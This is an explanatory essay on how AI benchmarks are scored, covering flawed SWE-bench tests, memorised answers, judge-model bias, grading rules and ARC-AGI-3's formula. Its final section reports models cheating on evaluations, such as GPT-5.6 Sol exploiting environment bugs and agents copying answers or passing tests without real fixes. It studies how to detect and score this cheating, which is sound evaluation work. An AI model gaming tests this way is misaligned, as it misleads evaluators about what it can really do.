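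Evaluators used different subsets of the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark because some tasks wouldn't run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-5's score came from 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 489, while Epoch AI used 484. Epoch AI expects its 16 omissions to change scores very little. It had also estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems contained errors, but that estimate turned out to be too low.

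By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 82 of these problems (59.4%) had serious flaws.

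In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool recognise type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data to expect. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the problem description, so a model that solved the problem correctly would fail if it gave its function a different name.

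In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. One task's description listed only a missing solution in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three separate issues. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The models nevertheless passed some problems of this kind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its working notes that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. Passing such a task is stronger evidence that a model has seen the answer than that it can program well.

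OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem over as many as 15 turns, trying to get them to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check whether it had given too much away in the strongest cases. GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential fix for one problem from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and fix from its identification number alone. This shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

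On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It argued that improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen during training. The benchmark had lost much of its construct validity, because its "software engineering" score partly measured memory and luck in guessing what the tests required.

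OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
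| Tasks judged faulty | at least 82 | 200 by AI agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of all tasks | at least 16% | 27% to 34% |
| Best score OpenAI cites | 80.9% | 80.3% |

If nobody could fairly solve the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to it. But the SWE-Bench Pro column shows that models can still pass some faulty tasks. About 30% of its tasks are broken, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 70%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Some of its tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. Lenient tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so knowing how many tasks are broken isn't enough to correct a score.

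OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically to test models. Bug reports and their fixes come out of long exchanges between colleagues, so they often don't make sense as isolated exam questions. This is a drawback of taking tasks from real work, but tasks written for a test lose some of the realism that made SWE-bench attractive.

### Running out of hard tasks

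A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its solvable tasks. It can still show that a model is weak, but it can't distinguish between strong ones.

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length, then finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well only if there are enough tasks on both sides of that point. In METR's set of 228 tasks, only five had an estimated length of 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and when it added the model to its public chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

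Five tasks give very little information. If a model solves three of them, its success rate is 60% with a standard error of 22 points. METR runs each task six times, but this doesn't help much, because models tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. For tasks lasting from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

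Because so few tasks are near the crossing point, the result also depends more on the shape of the curve METR fits. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the calculation that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

Adding long tasks makes horizon estimates more precise. The January update raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to build and to time. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the larger set was nearly saturated too.

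In November METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

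Tasks like these leave plenty of room for improvement and cover work the earlier set left out. Because they also change the domain, a model's result on a set that includes judging philosophy isn't directly comparable with a result on self-contained programming tasks, even if both are expressed in hours.

### Rating what each task demands

Measuring every task in human hours assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

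*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents ADeLe, a method that describes each task by the abilities it requires instead of by a single measure of difficulty. Its 18 scales include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the ability to work out what other people think. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to select smaller and cheaper versions of benchmarks, GPT-4o reads a task and a detailed rubric, then rates from 0 to 5 how much each ability contributes to success.

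The ratings make it possible to compare benchmarks by what they require, and to describe a model by the level of demand it can handle on each scale. Suppose a model's success depends only on a task's demand for quantitative reasoning:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 80% | 50% | 10% |

As in Burden's maze example, the score depends on the mix of tasks. It is 87.5% on a benchmark split equally between levels 1 and 2, but 30% on one split between levels 3 and 4. Before running a new benchmark split between levels 2 and 3, the evaluator can predict a score of 65%.

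Real tasks make several demands at once, so ADeLe uses an assessor, a separate statistical model trained on past results to predict success from all the ratings together. An evaluator should compare the assessor's accuracy with that of a simple guess. If a model solves 90% of tasks, always predicting success will be right 90% of the time. The assessor's probabilities should also match actual success rates. For example, the model should solve about 70% of the tasks to which the assessor gives a 70% chance of success. The most informative check uses kinds of tasks that weren't in the assessor's training data, since those are the ones for which people most need predictions.

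The method also depends on how well GPT-4o judges what each task requires. Its ratings are based on the text of the task, so they can't reflect a hidden test that requires the name `get_annotation`, a wrong answer in the key or a solution that the tested model has memorised. A model with a new combination of strengths has to attempt some rated tasks before anyone can predict its results on others.

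ADeLe can correct for a difference in difficulty between a benchmark and the work someone cares about, but only if they know what that work demands. A law firm that wants to predict how well a model would handle its cases would still need to rate the demands of a representative sample of them.

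## How is one attempt turned into a score?

Even with a representative set of cases, the law firm would need a way to mark the model's answers. A grader gives each attempt an item score, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the task has a fixed answer, a program can extract the model's answer and compare it with a key. If the task is to write code, evaluators usually run tests on the code. For a legal memo, they need an expert or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another system's answers.

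### Finding the answer in the output

Models usually surround their answer with an explanation, so evaluators use a program called an extractor to pick it out. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the choice of extractor matters. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Verma saved the responses and ran three extractors on the same text:

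| What the extractor takes as the answer | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.4% |
| The number after a marker made of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.9% |
| The number after a phrase such as "the answer is" or an equals sign | 720 | 54.6% |

The third extractor often picked up a number from the middle of the working. If a solution includes "6 + 6 = 12" on the way to a final answer of 18, an extractor that takes the 12 will mark it wrong. The first extractor did best here, but it would fail on a response that ends "18 eggs, which leaves 2 for tomorrow".

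The grader also needs rules for comparing an answer with the key, including how to treat commas, units and percentages. It should accept 18, 18.0 and $18 as the same answer. Verma recommends checking the whole procedure against a sample marked by hand.

No extractor can find an answer that the model didn't get to write. Evaluators limit the length of each response, and if the limit is too short, the model stops in the middle of its working and gets 0. Verma ran the same model on the same problems with different limits:

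| Limit (tokens) | Responses cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

In another run, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven final answers and corrected none. Evaluators can therefore detect the problem by counting how many responses reach the limit. Models that reason before answering need a higher limit. With reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all of them for reasoning and scored 8.4%, presumably because the extractor found some correct numbers in the reasoning.

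On multiple-choice tests, evaluators can avoid extraction by taking whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as its next token. This works only if the next token is where the model would put its answer. Verma tried it on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% when it wrote out its answers and 75.8% when Verma compared probabilities after a plain prompt. When Verma formatted the prompt as a chat and compared probabilities at the first position, the score fell to 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

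The chat format apparently led the model to start its reply with something other than a letter. Scores from this method and scores from written answers differed by 56 points for Qwen, 12.6 for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model, so evaluators can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed number of points. Larger models may follow a requested format more reliably, but if any model scores far below chance, evaluators have good reason to check the grader before concluding that the model is weak.

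### Passing the tests and passing review

Tests avoid the problem of extraction, because the code either passes or fails. But OpenAI found that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro reject some correct solutions and accept some incomplete ones. Even a sound test may not cover everything a project's maintainers care about.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgement. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The most recent model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, meaning accept it into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

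METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 points below the scores from the tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a rejected change. METR therefore concludes only that the models' test scores overstate how often their first attempt is good enough to merge, not that the models can't write acceptable code.

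The maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. OpenAI, by contrast, found that dozens of the benchmark's tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The results may differ because METR's sample was small and OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model often failed, where flawed tests are more likely. The maintainers also turned down a third of the human changes that had previously been merged, so they probably turned down some good changes that the tests had wrongly rejected.

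### Asking a judge model

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a judge model instead. It can rate one answer at a time, for example from 0 to 5, or compare two answers and choose the better one.

When two systems' answers are compared, their order affects which one wins. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that a system wins 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer comes first than when it comes second. If two systems are equally good and there are no ties, the one shown first would win about 54.3% of the time and the other 45.7%. This difference is larger than the typical improvement of about 7 points in the 53 published comparisons that Anand collected.

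Evaluators can cancel this bias by asking about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaging the results. Reversing the order doesn't remove other biases. The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, reported that judges tend to favour longer answers. It also gave weaker evidence that they favour their own answers. To reduce these biases, evaluators can compare answers of similar length, or use a judge from a different developer than any of the systems in the test.

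Rating one answer at a time avoids the bias towards the first answer, but judges then disagree more about which systems are better. Changing the instructions can reduce this disagreement. Anand needed 18 judges to reach a conventional standard of reliability with a general rubric scored from 0 to 5, but only 3 on the same prompts with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and include reference answers. One judge was enough when answers were compared in pairs, in both orders.

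Technical failures can also affect judge models. Some of Anand's judges returned nothing because they reasoned before answering and the length limit left room only for a score. When Anand asked judges the same question several times to measure their consistency, the service relaying the requests returned a saved copy of the first reply in 99.8% of cases. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

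Once Anand had fixed these problems, the judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were on a comparable task. That makes their scores easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses both tests and judge models to score attempts. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They listed what they would look for in a change and marked each criterion as either essential (a "blocker") or desirable. A change that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

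Suppose a task has three blockers worth 2 points each and four desirable criteria worth 1 point each. A change that meets all three blockers and one desirable criterion scores 7 out of 10. A change that meets two blockers and all four desirable criteria scores 0 because it misses a blocker, even though its points add up to 8.

The graders use several kinds of check:

- Ordinary tests check whether the change works. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to details such as the function names that the tested model chose.
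- The graders run the tested model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A test that passes there hasn't detected the fault.
- Limits on the size and location of the change stop the model from rewriting unrelated code.
- A judge model assesses qualities such as readability.

The first check addresses a problem in SWE-bench Verified, which rejected correct solutions for using a different function name. Each task's author also wrote a deliberately wrong solution to see whether it could get a good score, and a valid solution that differed from the official one to make sure it passed.

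The blockers require more than correct behaviour. In one task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, those lines will still go to the old place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored 0. Another maintainer might have treated it as a matter of style, and the 68% acceptance rate in METR's study suggests that such disagreements are common.

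Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if the task describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the model should fix both. Scores fell for all eight models that Cognition lists for both versions, including these five:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
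|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | **54.6%** | **45.5%** | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight. The new version also has larger tasks from more projects, so these numbers don't show how much of the drop is due to stricter grading. To find out, Cognition could grade the same solutions under both sets of criteria.

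Adding blockers can lower scores a lot even if each one is easy to meet. If a model meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass a task with 10 blockers 60% of the time and a task with 14 blockers 49% of the time.

### All-or-nothing credit and "emergent" abilities

The same arithmetic applies to any task in which every step has to be right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. A grader that gives partial credit for each correct step would report p instead.

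| Accuracy per step (partial credit) | Five steps, all correct | Twenty steps, all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises steadily from 50% to 90% goes from almost never completing a five-step task to completing it more than half the time. On a twenty-step task, most of the rise in the completion rate comes after the model reaches 90% per step.

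This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear once models pass a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives multi-step reasoning as an example. If such jumps are real, tests on small models may be a poor guide to what larger ones can do.

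Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps could come from how researchers scored the tests. They showed that some of the jumps became smooth curves when the score gave credit for getting closer to the right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how any pass mark can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose the quality of a model's answers varies around its average with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the pass mark is 50. As the average rises from 40 to 60, the pass rate rises from about 2% to 98%.

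Du and colleagues, however, still found jumps in performance when they used smoother measures, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. They concluded that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain point.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in the random choices made at the start of training. It scored each model by its loss on the worst token in the answer. This is a continuous version of all-or-nothing grading, in which one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The models still fell into separate clusters, so all-or-nothing grading alone hadn't created the difference between models that could add and those that couldn't.

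The survey also describes an analysis of two sets of public leaderboard results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models. The analysis found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. However, these benchmarks mix many kinds of question, so sudden gains on individual skills could add up to a smooth total.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing grading can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they also didn't object to all-or-nothing grading itself. Someone who needs five correct steps in a row gets little from a model that manages it 3% of the time and a lot from one that manages it 59% of the time, so for that person the jump in usefulness is real. Forecasters should also look at partial credit, because it can show progress well before the success rate rises.

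Partial credit is useful only if it rewards progress towards the goal, which the original grader in ComtradeBench failed to do.

### Several tries at the same task

Models often succeed at a task on one try and fail on the next, so evaluators may run each task several times. They can then average the results, count the task as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds (often written pass@k), or require all k to succeed (pass^k).

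If a model succeeds 70% of the time and its tries are independent, the same three tries have a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of including at least one success and a 34% chance (0.7³) of all succeeding.

These rules can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose the first model has a 70% chance of success on every task, while the second always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest:

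| Rule for three tries | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success | **97%** | 70% |
| Three successes | 34% | **70%** |

FrontierCode averages five runs, so these two models would tie. Real models are often closer to the second model, as METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 showed.

The right rule depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. One success is enough if a programmer can run tests and keep whichever solution works, or if an attacker can keep trying. But if a company lets a model send payments to customers without review, every mistake matters, so the third rule is more informative.

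### Charging for wrong answers

On GPQA Diamond, a wrong answer and no answer both score 0. A random guess earns 0.25 points on average, so guessing is better than leaving a question blank. This scoring rule poorly reflects many real uses, where a confident mistake does more harm than "I don't know".

An evaluator can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and no answer earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

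p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Cost of an error | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A cost of 1/3 makes a random guess among four options worth exactly nothing. Higher costs also discourage educated guesses.

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B answers 60, gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and leaves the other 40 blank. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, A scores higher, by 60 points to 55. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, B scores higher, by 50 to 20. B scores higher whenever the penalty is more than one seventh of a point per wrong answer.

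With a penalty for errors, the score depends on how well a model estimates its chance of being right as well as on its knowledge. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 90% will answer, but if its real chance is only 60%, it will lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The evaluator should tell the model the penalty, since otherwise the test partly measures whether the model's usual level of caution happens to suit the scoring formula. The evaluator also needs a rule for responses that reach the length limit, because they lose points if counted as errors but not if counted as blank.

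### ARC-AGI-3 and the price of extra moves

ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit for both how far a model gets in a game and how few actions it needs. Each game has several levels, which the player has to complete in order. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains, the score for a completed level is:

(h/a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. An uncompleted level scores 0. The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, and the final score is the average over all games. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

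Suppose a model completes the first four of five levels and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. It scores 0.25 on each completed level, so its score for the game is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15 = 16.7%. Simpler formulas would have given the same play a much higher score:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of levels completed | 80.0% |
| Share of levels, with more weight on later ones | 66.7% |
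| The same, multiplied by h/a | 33.3% |
| The same, with h/a squared (the actual formula) | 16.7% |

ARC Prize counts a player's actions to measure how efficiently the player learns. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* divides them into exploration, which reveals how the game works, and execution, which applies a strategy. People tend to explore briefly and then succeed, while a program that tries moves at random may eventually complete a level without understanding it. Later levels get more weight because the first is a tutorial that a player may pass by luck.

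*ARC-AGI-3* justifies squaring the ratio by saying that half credit for taking twice as many actions would be too generous. ARC Prize based the formula on a robotics measure called success weighted by path length, which gives a robot more credit for reaching its destination by a shorter route. That measure doesn't square the ratio, so it is a precedent for rewarding efficiency but not for the size of the penalty. The argument against half credit would also support cubing the ratio, which would give the model in the example 8.3%.

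momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that the squaring and the weights together make the score informative only for models that are already close to human performance. This was a fair description of the first results. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, which made it hard to tell a model that had completed several levels inefficiently from one that had barely started.

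Another objection concerns who set the human baseline. ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed. Its description of the result as "100% solvable by humans" therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can complete every game. In the data from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games (42%) were successful.

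The baseline for each level excludes people who failed to complete that level, much as METR's task lengths exclude failed attempts. Someone who completes every level with 1.5 times the baseline number of actions scores 44%. momom2's rough guess from ARC Prize's graphs is that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. A score of 100% therefore requires better than average human performance.

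The baseline is also least certain on the levels that carry the most weight. In one public game, only two of twelve people completed the sixth and final level, which accounts for 29% of the game's score. The baseline for that level is the larger of their two action counts. If that count had been 20% higher, a model's score on the level would be 44% higher, because the formula squares the ratio of the baseline to the model's own action count.

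At launch, the baseline was the second-best human result, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median result among people who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if an even number of people did. A baseline close to the best result partly rewarded luck, because in at least one level players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could rule out the best possible result.

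ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very good result on one level can make up for a poor one on another. A game's total still can't exceed 100%, and if some levels weren't completed, it can't exceed the weighted share of those that were.

Together, the two changes raised scores by about 0.5 percentage points for both people and models. One reason is that the baseline often moved very little. If two or three people completed a level, the new baseline is still the second-best result, and if four or five did, it is the third-best. The effect on models was also small because their scores were close to zero. If the baseline for a level rises from 10 actions to 15, a model that takes 100 actions goes from 1% to 2.25%, but one that takes 20 goes from 25% to 56%. The same revision could have changed the scores of later models much more.

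The new maximum is ambiguous, which could affect those models too. ARC Prize's documentation limits the level score to 1.15, but the equation in the paper limits h/a to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of 1.32. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level of a five-level game, and a model takes 40 actions on level 4 and 16 on each of the others. It would score 91% under the documentation's limit, 100% under the paper's equation and 80% under the original maximum.

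To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that takes more than five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because the model would score less than 4% on that level anyway. But stopping also prevents the model from reaching later levels, which carry more weight. The effect is negligible only if a model that is very slow on one level would also be slow on the levels after it.

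Squaring also makes a middling score hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, could have completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or matched the baseline on most levels and failed some of the later ones. For example, a model that matches the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and fails the fifth gets 66.7%. A model that matches the baseline on every level gets 100%, and so does one that needs half as many actions.

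## How should attempts that break the rules be scored?

All of these scoring rules assume that the subject did the task, but an AI agent can sometimes pass without doing it, for example by finding the answers in the test environment. METR (2026) calls this cheating and defines it as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task forbids. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a similar definition and adds that the label doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

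An evaluator who finds cheating in an attempt can count the attempt as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. The choice hardly matters if cheating is rare, but in June 2026 it changed the result so much that METR couldn't say how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was.

### Three time horizons from the same runs

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but this time it also published the results of the other two treatments:

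| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The model's behaviour is identical in all three rows, yet the last figure is at least 24 times the first. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and the last is far beyond the range that METR's task set can measure reliably.

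How cheating is scored can also change how models rank. The Decoder compares GPT-5.6 Sol with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is lower than Mythos Preview's if cheating counts as failure, but could be far higher if it counts as success. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, had a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and 13 hours with cheating counted as success, according to the news site gentic.news. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, falls between those two estimates.

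Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model, as it currently behaves, completes a task within the rules. Counting it as success measures how often the model passes by any means. Excluding attempts that cheat measures how often the model succeeds when it doesn't cheat. None of these measures how often the model would succeed if it always followed the rules, which is what many readers want to know.

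Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly once, and passes by cheating five times. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if those attempts are excluded, and 90% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats only when it is stuck, the five cheating attempts would otherwise have failed, and 40% is the right estimate of how often it would succeed without cheating. If it cheats at random, those attempts would probably have gone like the other five, and 80% is the right estimate. The scores alone don't show which is true.

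Excluding attempts in which the model cheats also removes data on METR's few long tasks, which largely determine a strong model's time horizon. If the model cheats in every attempt at one of these tasks, METR has no data left for it. This happened with several informative long tasks, which is why the interval's upper end is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. That may well be right, but METR's own test contributed little to the conclusion, which was based on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

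### When a shortcut makes a score misleading

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched the logs of its past evaluations and found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a secret string, all 14 models sometimes tried to guess the string, but none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem, which raised its score by one percentage point.

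An agent may also try a forbidden shortcut, gain nothing from it and then solve the task properly. If evaluators fail every run that contains an attempt to cheat, they count this legitimate solution as a failure. That may be appropriate in a test of behaviour, but it makes a capability score too low.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, offer a more precise test. They define protocol validity as the requirement that an agent must need the intended ability in order to succeed. By "protocol" they mean the entire evaluation, including the environment and the information available to the agent, not just the scoring. They look for three things in each run:

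- The evaluation exposed a shortcut, such as a published solution or a readable file of answers.
- The agent used it.
- The grader gave credit for the result, so the score overstates the intended ability.

An agent passes this test if it reads a hidden file but doesn't use it in its answer, or if it copies from the file but gets no credit. But a score can be misleading without any cheating. In one run, a model read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks. Web search is usually allowed, but it can also make a score misleading if the task is meant to test reasoning and the answer is online.

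Shao and colleagues measure the inflation as:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

If 10% of runs on a benchmark use a shortcut, and each scores 0.5 points out of 1 higher than it would have on the same task without the shortcut, the benchmark score is 5 percentage points too high.

Their July 2026 audit covered 2,385 traces, or records of runs, from 15 agent benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Audited | Flagged |
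|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science (research questions) | 494 passing runs | 331 (67.0%) |
| AutoLab (research and engineering) | 36 tasks | 24 (66.7%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 runs already under suspicion | 23 (21.7%) |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 111 runs | 5 (4.5%) |
| MLS-Bench Lite (machine-learning research) | 139 runs | 0 |

The percentages measure different things. The flagged Frontier Science runs make up about 34% of all 960 attempts, and in most of them the agent found the paper behind the question and copied from it. The AutoLab figure is the share of tasks that exposed a shortcut, and the agent solved some of those without using it. The SWE-bench Verified runs were suspicious to begin with, so their rate is probably higher than the rate for the whole benchmark. Four other benchmarks in the audit have the same limitation.

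Shao and colleagues could calculate G in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The smallest gap comes from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gap. One of the other cases is a test they constructed themselves, and two come from the developers of another benchmark. The five cases show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but not how much shortcuts typically add.

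### How reliably can evaluators find cheating?

Reading thousands of long traces by hand is impractical, so Shao and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a judge to examine suspicious parts of each run. The judge had to cite evidence for its verdict, and further checks confirmed that the cited evidence existed. On 53 Frontier Science traces that humans had also labeled, the judge caught 29 of the 38 runs that had copied from a source (76%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 that had worked out the answer honestly. It flagged none of the three that had answered from memory.

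Of the 31 runs the judge flagged, 29 had copied, a precision of 94%. But copying was very common in this sample. If only 50 of 1,000 runs involved cheating and the judge made errors at the same rates, it would catch about 38 of them and wrongly flag about 158 honest runs, so only about one flagged run in five would be a real case. The sample's 12 honest runs are too few to estimate its false-alarm rate well, and the judge flagged none of the 139 MLS-Bench runs, so it must raise fewer false alarms there. Even so, automatically failing every flagged run could introduce a larger error than the one it was meant to correct.

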